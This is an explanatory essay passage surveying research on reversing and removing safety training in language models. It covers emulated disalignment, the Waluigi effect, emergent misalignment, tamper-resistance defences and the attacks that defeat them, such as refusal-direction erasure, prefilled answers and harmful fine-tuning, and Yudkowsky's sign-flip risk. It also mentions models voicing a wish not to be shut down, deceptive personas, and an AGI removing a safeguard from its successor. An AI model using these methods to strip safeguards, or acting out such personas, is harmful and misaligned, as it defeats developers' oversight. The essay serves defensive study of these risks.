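Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Emulated Disalignment* that anyone with a base model and its safety-trained version already has such a score. Comparing the two models shows which answer the reward favoured, and how strongly, even if the developers never published the reward. In the toy case, training cut the probability of the harmful answer from 10% to 0.2% and raised that of the harmless one. An attacker can reverse the score to favour harmful answers without training anything.

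Zhou and colleagues tested this on four families of early open-weight models, mostly with about 7 billion weights. They used three sets of user questions, tested harmless and harmful questions separately, and had two automatic graders judge the answers, for a total of 48 comparisons. The reversal produced the highest share of harmful answers in 43 of them. The table gives the average share for each family.

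| Model family | Safety-trained model told to be malicious | Base model told to be malicious | Reversal using only the base model | Reversal using the safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

The control reversal used only the base model, contrasting its malicious behaviour with its ordinary behaviour. It still produced two-thirds of the total increase for Alpaca and more than half for Llama 1, though little of it for Mistral. Safety training gave the attacker useful information, but the base models already contained a good deal of it.

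These figures count against another of West and Aydin's predictions, that better-aligned models will be easier to manipulate with prompts. In every model family, the safety-trained model was the least harmful when told to be malicious. But a bare instruction is a crude form of manipulation, and a cleverer prompt might have worked better.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the strong claim by training a series of models on the same human preferences, varying the strength of the training 64-fold, and reversing each model. Over most of the range, safer models became more harmful when reversed. The pattern did not hold at the strongest settings, where the reversed models tended to give answers too short to contain much harm. This looks like a limit of the reversal shortcut rather than real protection, because models trained directly on a reversed reward were much more harmful at those settings.

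This is the best evidence for the claim, but it is somewhat circular. A reward model trained on the same preferences scored the results, so the experiment measured harm on the scale it had reversed. A model can score very badly on that scale without being good at planning harm.

Later work has found signs of the clean separation that West and Aydin describe. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, identified weights that models need to write harmful answers, then set them to zero. They changed at most 0.001% of the weights, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers became much rarer, even when a jailbreak had disabled refusal, and the models kept most of their other abilities. Zeroing weights identified from requests for malware also reduced hate speech.

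Harmful and useful abilities were more entangled in base models, so removing the harmful ones did more damage to the useful ones. In saved copies of OLMo-3, a separation between the two that went beyond refusal appeared only once developers began training the model to prefer good answers to bad ones.

Safety training therefore seems to isolate weights that help a model answer harmful requests. But an attacker can already get a model to answer such requests by removing refusal. Orgad and colleagues used this separation to make models safer, and nobody has shown that it would help produce a model that seeks harm by itself.

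### The Waluigi effect

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, written a year before emulated disalignment, Nardo (2023) made a similar argument about characters. The title refers to Waluigi, Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. Nardo argued that training a chatbot to have a good property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite.

Part of the argument is that rules tend to appear near people breaking them. If a forum bans discussion of pink elephants, someone there has probably been discussing them, and a model trained on such text learns to associate the rule with its violation. Similarly, villains in fiction are often the opposites of the heroes. The couple in *101 Dalmatians* are kind and love dogs, so a reader partly expects a villain like Cruella de Vil.

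Nardo also argues that it takes a lot of information to define traits such as politeness and honesty, but very little to specify whether a character has a trait or its opposite. Once developers have specified a polite, honest assistant, it therefore takes little more information to specify a rude, dishonest one. Of Nardo's arguments, this is the most similar to changing a sign in a robot's code.

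This argument is less convincing for common traits. A base model has already learned about politeness and rudeness from ordinary text, so training it to be polite should not make rudeness much easier to find. A character may also have several opposites. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from their usual assistant character, the models often took on a mystical persona rather than a villainous one.

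Nardo also conjectured that a long conversation will eventually bring out the villain. A villain can pretend to be good, so a friendly remark never quite rules one out, but a single hostile remark rules out the good character, who has no reason to act like a villain. Nardo's evidence included Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile in some conversations in early 2023 and, in the examples Nardo had seen, did not become friendly again.

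Readers found a problem with the mathematics. Suppose a chatbot has an equal chance of being Luigi, who always says A, or Waluigi, who says A half the time and B the other half. Each A makes Luigi more likely. After ten A's in a row, the chance that the chatbot is Waluigi has fallen from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,025. Over an endless conversation, the chance of ever seeing a B is only 50%.

Other readers replied that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If it could use only the last ten remarks, the chance of Waluigi would never fall below 1 in 1,025, and a B would eventually appear. Nardo then conceded that the change was not inevitable, because a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

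Nardo claimed that reinforcement learning from human feedback might make the problem worse. A deceptive villain gives the same good answers as a sincere assistant during training, so raters would reward both. One commenter pointed out that this explains only why training might fail to remove the villain. To make the villain stronger than the sincere assistant, training would have to reward something that only the villain did. Nardo cited experiments in which more of this training made models express worrying preferences, such as a wish not to be shut down, but this is far from showing that a hidden villain had grown stronger.

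### A good Terminator in 1984

An experiment from 2025 produced something much more like a Waluigi. The paper that reported the model trained on 90 harmless facts about Hitler also describes one trained on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*, a robot sent back in time to protect a boy. When the researchers told this model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film, which is set in that year. That Terminator has come to kill the boy's future mother. Bruce Schneier's blog post *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces the paper's abstract.

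As Nardo would have predicted, training the model on a good character also made the evil version available. This is a problem for anyone who screens fine-tuning data, because the data contained no malicious examples to find. The model must have got the malevolent goals elsewhere, most obviously from what it had learned about the films in pre-training. Fine-tuning seems to have led the model to act as a character from the films, and the date seems to have determined which one. This does not show that more thorough training on good goals would make the inverted model more harmful. The result also may not extend to most virtues, since few have a famous film about their opposite.

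### Models that never had safety training

If safety training provides the knowledge that makes a corrupted model dangerous, models without that training should be harder to corrupt. The main experiments on emergent misalignment could not test this because they used finished chat models. Betley and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code and compared it with the post-trained version.

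After this fine-tuning, the base model answered every question with code, so the researchers put their questions inside a programming task. The base model still gave misaligned answers at a high rate, but a base model trained on secure code did not. The misaligned answers were also more frequent than those from the post-trained version in the same test. Betley and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not require safety training.

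The researchers advise caution about the exact rates, because insecure code and malice can be hard to tell apart. One answer was code that would make a web page display "join my cult", which could count as either. They used a stricter filter for these models and checked by hand that the remaining misaligned answers usually contained more than insecure code.

The base model may also have received some safety training before release, since Orgad and colleagues found that Qwen's base models refused some harmful requests.

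OpenAI could make a cleaner comparison because it had a version of GPT-4o trained to be helpful but not to refuse. Before any harmful fine-tuning, this version already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, though only in a few areas. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both this version and the ordinary GPT-4o on bad advice, and the two became about equally misaligned, so safety training had made no meaningful difference.

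Wang and colleagues got a different result for o3-mini, which they trained with rewards for bad answers instead of written examples. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that a model's original behaviour matters more in this kind of training because the model learns from answers it has written itself. Betley and colleagues cite only the o3-mini result, which makes safety training look more protective than it does when both results are considered. Still, safety training did not make the corrupted model worse in any of these comparisons.

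Orgad and colleagues give another reason to doubt that emergent misalignment uses what safety training has isolated. Deleting the weights that help a model answer harmful requests did not prevent emergent misalignment after later fine-tuning. Deleting a different small set of weights did reduce it, and in most cases a set found using one kind of bad advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another.

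Much of a corrupted model's knowledge of evil therefore probably comes from general training. But what a model learned in pre-training does not determine where it will misbehave. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared pre-trained and narrowly fine-tuned models on the harmlessness of their answers to the same 1,414 everyday questions. The correlation averaged 0.30, which corresponds to only about 9% of the variation between questions. The choice of fine-tuning data evidently matters too.

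Model size may also matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, with the effect concentrated in the largest models. This would make sense if a model must know a lot about people and stories before it can generalize from one bad habit to a bad character. But large and small models can also differ in their safety training, so the pattern doesn't show whether size itself is responsible.

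### How to separate the two explanations

A proper test would have to vary pre-training and safety training independently. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did part of this by pre-training four 6.9-billion-weight models on text that differed in how it portrayed AI. They then gave the models scenarios with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals.

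| Pre-training text | Misaligned choices by the base model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% |

All four models became misaligned after narrow harmful fine-tuning, so removing most discussion of AI did not prevent this. But the filter, which targeted discussion of AI and hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, left in text about human murderers, dictators and swindlers. A model could learn just as much about evil from that text.

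One result suggests that knowledge of evil can also help make a model safer. After all four models received the same post-training, the one previously trained on extra stories of AI behaving badly made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. This supports West and Aydin's premise that learning what is good involves learning what is bad, though here the knowledge seems to have helped the developers.

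To separate the explanations, researchers could pre-train one model on ordinary text and another on text with as much cruelty and villainy removed as possible. They would make several copies of each, give the copies different amounts of safety training, and apply the same harmful fine-tuning to all of them. They would also need to try reversing the safety training, as Zhou and colleagues did, because the two kinds of attack may produce different results. Each of Tice and colleagues' pre-training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, so a large laboratory could afford two.

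If the knowledge of evil comes from general training, the copies of the filtered model should stay fairly mild after corruption, however much safety training they have had. If it comes from safety training, the copies with the most safety training should become the most harmful. The most informative copy would be the filtered model with the strongest safety training, because nearly all its knowledge of evil would have come from that training.

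## Can a model be trained so that its safeguards survive tampering?

Ordinary safety training does little to stop someone who has a model's weights from training its refusals away, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. This is hard because the developer of an open-weight model must add them before release, after which an attacker can study and change the weights indefinitely.

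A useful attack has to produce a model that is both harmful and competent, so a defence can work by preventing either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen published defences by which of the two they target. Twelve are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three let it learn this behaviour but are meant to ruin its general abilities in the process.

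### Rehearsing the attack

One of the best-known defences is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2025. During training, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that an attacked copy would be less harmful. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give the objective, which in simplified form is

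L(θ) = L_harm(attack(θ)) + λ × L_ability(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after the rehearsed attack. L_harm is large if the attacked copy is more likely to give a harmful answer than to refuse. L_ability is large if the original has become worse at ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much L_ability counts toward the total. Training adjusts θ to make the total as small as possible. Ordinary safety training measures harm only at θ, so it doesn't account for later tampering.

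Rehearsals are short because each adjustment to the original needs a new one, and running so many takes a lot of compute. Kuo and colleagues' own versions of TAR rehearsed between 4 and 16 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Booster, a related method that takes less compute, rehearses a single step.

### Making harmful training backfire

SEAM, another defence from 2025, tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. At each step, training works out a direction in which to move the weights. SEAM compares the direction that would improve harmful answers, g_harm, with the direction that would improve ordinary ones, g_ordinary, and adds this term to the objective:

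L_backfire = cos(g_harm, g_ordinary)

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_harm = (3, 4) and g_ordinary = (4, 3). The cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so an attacker who trains for harm also improves the model's ordinary answers. If SEAM could change g_ordinary to (−4, −3), the cosine would be −0.96, and each step towards harm would make the model's ordinary answers worse.

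In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to get the same effect from the training examples alone. They teach a model to answer harmful requests with good answers to some other question, such as instructions for making coffee in reply to a question about killing someone. An attacker then has to make those good answers less likely, which Chen and colleagues expect to damage the model's ability to write good answers in general. They prove only that this can happen in a simplified model under certain conditions, not that it will happen in a real one.

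These methods resemble Marius Stücheli's idea of a robot that would become bad at doing harm if someone inverted its ethics. But SEAM has to create the connection between ethics and competence through training, and further training might break that connection.

### Disrupting activations and rehearsing the loss of refusal

Representation noising, or RepNoise, trains the model to make the activations that harmful answers produce look like random noise, so that an attacker's fine-tuning has less to build on. Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, similarly disrupt the internal processing behind harmful answers.

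These defences hide or scramble what the model learned in pre-training, and some of it may be recoverable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports this problem with unlearning, a family of methods for making a model forget dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods.

Other defences train a model to resist "abliteration", the popular term for erasing its refusal direction. ReFAT simulates the erasure during training so that the model learns to refuse without relying on that direction. At each training step, Kuo and colleagues' abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) finds the layer where erasing the direction would help an attacker most, erases it there, and makes the altered model worse at producing harmful answers.

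### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Developers of these defences mostly tested them in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test them all in the same way. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Two kinds fine-tune a model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its activations while it runs. The 21 models included five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, among them TAR, ReFAT and circuit breakers.

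An automatic grader called StrongREJECT scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each model and each kind of tampering, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 variations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. Without this limit, full fine-tuning gave one Qwen model a high harmfulness score but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

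Even with the limit, every model, including all five defended versions, reached an average harmfulness above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The unprotected Llama 3 8B reached 0.88. TAR did best among the defended versions, with a worst case about 0.12 below the unprotected model's, but its MMLU-Pro score before tampering was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues traced 8 points of that loss to a failure to answer in the requested format. The rest came from wrong answers.

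The limit is relative to each model's own starting score, so an attacker who tampered with the TAR version still ended up with a weak model. This offers some protection, but the developer's honest users would have the same weak model.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood all of the attacks. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet these models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious tampering.

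A larger model was not more resistant to tampering either. In a smaller test, harmful fine-tuning brought a Llama model with 70 billion weights to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. The larger model may have scored higher because it gave more specific and convincing answers once it complied.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM are designed for an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks that involve no training. One erases the refusal direction, and the other starts the model's answer with a few compliant words. They trained their own defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection. The last column gives each model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, before any attack.

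| Model | Harmful answers with no attack | Answer started for it | Refusal erased | Both attacks | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% | 47.4% |

SEAM's weak result makes sense, because SEAM damages a model only when the model undergoes harmful training, and erasing refusal involves none. The model keeps its general abilities, along with whatever it learned about weapons and fraud in pre-training.

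TAR did much better than SEAM, even though the test favored the attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the erasure and counted a request as answered if any of them produced a harmful reply. An attacker with the weights could do the same, but would have to sort through 96 replies. With a single version chosen in advance, the success rate was 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR, barely more than with no attack.

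The results for TAR are less clear on the paper's two other sets of requests. The main comparison gives success rates of 62% and 33%, but a later table gives 68% and 77% for what is labelled the same test. The BeaverTails figures are consistent throughout.

TAR also made the model less useful. Its MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 47.4%, which is a loss of nearly half its margin above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. It also refused 2.4% of harmless instructions, compared with 0.1% for the undefended model. Some of its apparent safety may just reflect lower ability, since a model that answers badly will also give fewer answers that a judge considers harmful.

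ART reduced the success of erasure but did not come close to stopping it. In a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, adding ART had these effects:

| Defence | Erasure succeeds without ART | Erasure succeeds with ART | Harmless requests refused without ART | Harmless requests refused with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 49% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5.0% |

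A chatbot that refuses one harmless request in nine would annoy its users, although adding ART to TAR reduced unnecessary refusals. In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone cut the success rate of erasure from 99% to 65% but did nothing against harmful fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time. With TAR and ART together, erasure succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%.

Erasure succeeded against TAR alone 83% of the time in this last test, compared with 26% in the main one. The two experiments had different set-ups, and a developer choosing a defence would want to know which details caused such a large gap.

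### Why thousands of steps became several hundred

Papers that introduce defences often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. According to Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked the defended models.

Much of the gap comes from testing a defence against the attack its designers had in mind. Zloczower and colleagues describe how Xiangyu Qi and others re-examined RepNoise and TAR. Changing the random seed, the training software, the training schedule, the format of the prompts or the fine-tuning data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original tests. An attacker whose first attempt failed would probably try several of these changes anyway.

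The speed of training matters too. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how many training steps it took to raise Llama 3.1 8B's score above 60% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. They stopped each attempt after about 510 steps.

| Defence | Slowest training | Faster training | Faster still |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 |
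| RepNoise | not reached | 40 | 30 |
| TAR | not reached | 126 | 66 |

Both defences would have appeared to work in a test at only the slowest speed. At the faster speeds, RepNoise added about ten steps to the attack, while TAR made it three or four times as long. However, TAR's model also started with a lower score, so it had more to relearn.

Even a correctly tested defence can fail if the attacker keeps fine-tuning the model. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and continued the same harmful fine-tuning for 3,375 steps, at three speeds. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, raising its StrongREJECT score by an average of 0.37. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first third of the steps. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the six defended models had final scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

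One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never passed 0.07. But Zephyr with VAA scored 0.43 on general ability before the attack, compared with 0.66 for ordinary Zephyr. In some other runs, the attack made the model more harmful only by also making it less capable. Each run used a single random seed, so the small differences between defences may not mean much, but the overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance.

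Zloczower and colleagues explain the failures by what each defence protects against. Training a model against short simulated attacks protects it only from short attacks, and a defence that resists small changes to the weights fails once the changes become large. Simulating longer attacks would help, but the attacker can check the result and keep training, and in most settings someone who can run a hundred training steps can also run a thousand.

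### A mathematical limit

Rosati and colleagues asked whether any defence could make harmful training arbitrarily slow. Their defence, SpecDef, multiplies some quantities in one layer of the network by a huge factor and adds another layer that cancels the effect. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but disrupts training.

Rescaling a model's weights can make it harder to retrain without changing its output. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and an attacker wants to raise the product ab from 1 to 2. Training reduces the error ½(ab − 2)², and each step changes each weight in proportion to the other. If a and b are both 1, a step size of 0.1 raises each to 1.1 and their product to 1.21. If the developer had instead released the model with a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, the product would still be 1, but the same step size would raise b by 100 and the product to about 100,000.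 The attacker could take steps a million times smaller, but then other weights in the network would hardly move, and the computer might round their changes to zero.

In Rosati and colleagues' tests, harmful fine-tuning wrecked the model at every speed they tried, provided the factor was large enough. Before the attack, the defence changed ordinary test scores by at most one point. Applying it to ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds.

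But an attacker who understands the trick can undo it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that someone could combine the paired layers, which in the toy model means multiplying 1,000 by 0.001. They also prove that a more general method works, in which an attacker spreads a large factor over additional layers so that each contains only a small one. A factor of a million, for instance, becomes three factors of 100. The model grows in proportion to the number of layers added, while the factor in each layer shrinks very quickly.

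The test used a protected model that originally had 360 million weights. Against the strongest protection, the attack raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which a good gaming computer could handle.

The proof covers defences that slow training by manipulating the size of a network's weights. Rosati and colleagues argue that, under fairly standard assumptions, this is the only way to slow training without limit. SpecDef also blocks all fine-tuning, including for uses such as legal drafting and medical note-taking that lead people to download open-weight models, so many developers would reject it even if it were secure.

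Showing that a model has lost the relevant information also doesn't guarantee that its safeguards will survive tampering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) construct a simple mathematical model whose internal representation contains no information about the correct answers to a task, but which can learn them in one step. Real chatbots may not be like this. But a developer who wants to promise that relearning will be slow has to show something about how the model responds to training, as well as what information it contains at release.

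### Newer defences

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes rehearsals longer without making them unaffordable. Its method, PATCHER, runs an attack of several hundred steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then reuses that change for up to a thousand steps of defensive training:

L(θ) = α × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L_safe(θ)

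L_safe is small when the model gives safe answers. The first term of the formula measures L_safe after the attack and the second measures it before, and the main experiments weighted the two equally. Rehearsals of 50 steps gave little protection. Longer rehearsals gave more, up to about 300 steps, after which the benefit levelled off.

The results depended heavily on whether the attacker's examples resembled the rehearsed ones. The main experiments used a model with 1.5 billion weights and an attack of 1,000 examples, most of them harmless mathematics problems.

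| Attacker's harmful examples | Attack success with ordinary safety training | Attack success with PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| From the same collection as the rehearsals | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| From a second collection | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| From a third collection | 76.1% | 71.4% |

An attacker could look for examples like those in the third set, or use more examples, since the protection also weakened as the attack dataset grew. But PATCHER preserved the model's ability to learn mathematics from the harmless examples, and it took only 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary safety training. The extra time is a much smaller drawback than TAR's loss of general knowledge. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all these tests, the opposite of its result in TamperBench, so comparisons that rely on one team's version of a rival method are somewhat suspect.

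Other recent work focuses on attacks that erase refusal. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds decoys to a trained model's weights to mislead anyone looking for the real refusal direction. The method needs only a small set of prompts and no retraining, so a developer could apply it just before release. A further edit counteracts the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) relies on deception instead. A model can still represent a request as harmful after an attacker removes its refusal, so a developer can change what it tells that attacker. A would-be poisoner might then get a confident answer that doesn't work. But training models on subtly wrong answers is also one of the ways researchers have produced emergent misalignment, so a developer who used this method would need to check that the model did not also deceive honest users.

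*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also mentions encrypting a model's weights so that the model can be run or changed only after an authorised decryption step. This protection would not depend on how well the attacks rehearsed in training match real ones, but nobody has yet demonstrated it on a leading model.

### What a delay is worth

Casper and colleagues hope only to make tampering take more work, and the case for such defences is strongest when nobody intends any harm. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents has no reason to keep going until the safeguards fail. Hossain and colleagues tested a weak attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. With tuned settings, the defence Booster cut the resulting harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 in a Qwen model, but only to 0.41 in a Llama model. It was nearly useless against a strong attack.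 Rosati and colleagues distinguish "safety" (preventing accidents) from "security" (resisting an adversary), and they consider slower training useful mainly for safety.

Making safeguards harder to remove should also deter some malicious people, especially those with little skill or computing power. Rosati and colleagues do not expect it to stop a state that wants help with weapons. But a skilled attacker who publishes the altered weights does the work for everyone else. A defence that takes a day to break therefore delays the first harmful copy by a day, but does not delay the people who use that copy later. The delay still helps if people can use the time to take other precautions.

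The side effects of these defences affect everyone who uses the model, and the defences can't protect anyone if people avoid them. A developer might accept PATCHER's longer training, but few would accept a 20-point drop in general knowledge, and customers who noticed the drop could switch to a rival's unprotected model.

These experiments also measure only the removal of safeguards, since they count harmful answers to harmful requests. None tested whether a defence prevents emergent misalignment, where the fine-tuning data may contain only innocent requests and insecure code. SEAM and the coffee-recipe defence both build their traps around harmful requests, so it is quite possible that such data would never trigger them. If so, a care assistant with either defence could resist being trained to obey a poisoner and still learn to recommend the peanut noodles unprompted.

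## Is it safer to leave out the knowledge that an inverted system would use?

Tamper-resistant training is meant to stop people from misusing what a model has learned. Developers could instead leave some knowledge out, so that an inverted system would have less to use. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that an early, very powerful AI should never contain a description of the fates people dread most. More recently, developers of language models have tried leaving out technical subjects such as virology.

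### One sign away from the worst future

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI capable enough to reshape the world. Yudkowsky calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than an AGI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He wants the design of any AGI to be very different from every design that would bring about such an outcome. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) similarly treats suffering on a vast scale as a danger to consider alongside human extinction.

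Suppose the designers could write a function V that scored every possible future exactly as people would value it. An AGI that maximised V would be wonderful, but it would be almost identical in design to one that maximised −V, which would seek the future people would hate most. A cosmic ray that changed a single bit of memory might flip the sign. V would also help a blackmailer, because the lowest-scoring future is the most effective threat against an AGI that maximises V.

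A rougher version of V would be less dangerous to reverse. Brian Tomasik points out in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that the more precisely people specify their values, the worse the outcome if those values are reversed. For example, if campaigners convinced everyone that insects matter, a reversed AGI would torment insects as well as people.

Tomasik also gives a real example of a typo that reversed a message. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email that looked like a security warning from Google. The staff member who replied meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and attackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

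### Giving the system a decoy

Yudkowsky considers a patch that adds a second function, W, to the AGI's original goal, V. Under W, the worst possible outcome is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code written on it. An AGI with the combined goal U = V + W would avoid making such paper, which takes no effort. If the sign of U flipped, the AGI would fill the universe with the paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. A blackmailer would also threaten to make the paper instead of threatening torture.

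Suppose, using invented numbers, that V assigns 100 points to a universe of good lives, 0 to a lifeless universe and −100 to a universe of torment. W assigns −1,000 to a universe full of the marked paper and 0 to everything else.

| Goal | Good lives | Torment | Marked paper | What the AGI pursues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 100 | −100 | 0 | Good lives |
| −V | −100 | 100 | 0 | Torment |
| V + W | 100 | −100 | −1,000 | Good lives |
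| −(V + W) | −100 | 100 | 1,000 | Marked paper |
| −V + W | −100 | 100 | −1,000 | Torment |

The patch fails in the case shown in the last row. If the error flips only V, the decoy keeps its normal sign and protects nobody. An error could be even narrower and affect only the part of V that deals with pain.

Yudkowsky rejects the patch for a different reason. He thinks the AGI would probably delete the decoy. An AGI able to design its own successor would notice that anyone's only reason to make the marked paper is that W rates it as terrible. Leaving W out of the successor would make the paper much less likely, so it would be an improvement by the AGI's current goal. The successor would then have only V, and flipping one sign would turn that into −V.

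He suggests fixing the patch by making W concern some trivial event that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would not prevent that event, so the AGI would have a reason to keep W and prevent the event itself. The designers would have to weight W so that the AGI devoted only a little effort to this. That seems hard, because W must also outweigh torment if the sign flips, and an AGI that rated a trivial event as worse than universal torment might go to great lengths to prevent the event.

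Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has suggested making the sign irrelevant. For example, the care assistant could have a small light that counts as 1 when on and −1 when off, and maximise this number multiplied by a lunch score between 0 and 1. Normally it would turn the light on and bring the best lunch. If the sign of the whole product flipped, it would turn the light off and still bring the best lunch. Like the decoy, this fails if the error is inside the lunch score. Neither device would stop a saboteur who had read the code and knew which sign to change.

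### A system that never represents the worst

Yudkowsky's deeper proposal is to leave the worst outcomes out of the AGI's goal. He imagines a limited "Task AGI" that carries out particular jobs and avoids all side effects except those its operators have approved, so it doesn't need to rank how bad they are. If the sign of its goal flipped, it might well kill everyone, but the goal would contain nothing that identifies a fate worse than death.

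He accepts that this does not protect against ordinary extinction. Any AGI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that answers 34 is close to one that answers −34, and engineers can only try to prevent the error. Fates worse than death are a much smaller set of outcomes, so he thinks designers can stay well away from them.

The principle also rules out telling an early AGI to learn all human values, because complete knowledge of what people value would include what they value least. Yudkowsky thinks learning from labelled examples might be acceptable if the labellers used a single label for "dead or worse".

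On a smaller scale, the care assistant's designers could give cold soup, stale pasta and peanut noodles the same label, "unsuitable". An inverted assistant would have no preference among the three, so the resident might get the noodles one day in three instead of every day. But an assistant working as intended would have no preference either, so if the kitchen had only those three dishes left, it would be as likely to bring her the noodles as the cold soup.

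A reader on Arbital, which hosted the article, made the same objection on a larger scale. An AGI that treats death and fates worse than death alike would have no basis for choosing between them. It would also refuse to let a severely ill person die, however much they begged. Tomasik mentions a more drastic option, a system that values happiness and ignores suffering. Reversing it would not produce torment, but even when working as intended, it would have no reason to relieve pain for its own sake.

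Another reader doubted that a machine could learn what people value without learning what they hate. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, the machine has to compare that with being in pain. With coarse labels, a separate evaluation function might not contain this comparison, even if the rest of the system knew about torture. But a language model has no separate evaluation function, and pre-training has already exposed it to many descriptions of suffering.

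### Whether anyone would notice in time

Some people think Yudkowsky's precaution is unnecessary because developers would notice a flipped sign early. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one commenter argued that a reversed AGI would produce the worst outcome only if almost everything else worked, including its description of human values. If that description were wrong, the AGI would "just use us for fuel and building material". Another participant thought a reversed system could not hide the error during training, because learning to deceive people takes time.

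These are good arguments about accidents early in training. They are weaker if the system already understands people when it receives its goal, or if a memory fault flips the sign once the system is in use. They do not apply to sabotage, since a saboteur who noticed the flipped sign would want it that way.

Tomasik shows why even a very small chance of a flipped sign might matter. If the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, giving an AGI the goal of preventing suffering could remove at most that millionth, while a flipped sign would produce all the suffering that is possible. On this crude calculation, the goal does more harm than good if the chance of a flip is above one in a million. The most sceptical commenter gave the same figure as an upper limit for a system trained from scratch. Neither number is a measurement, and Tomasik has no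 firm opinion on the answer.

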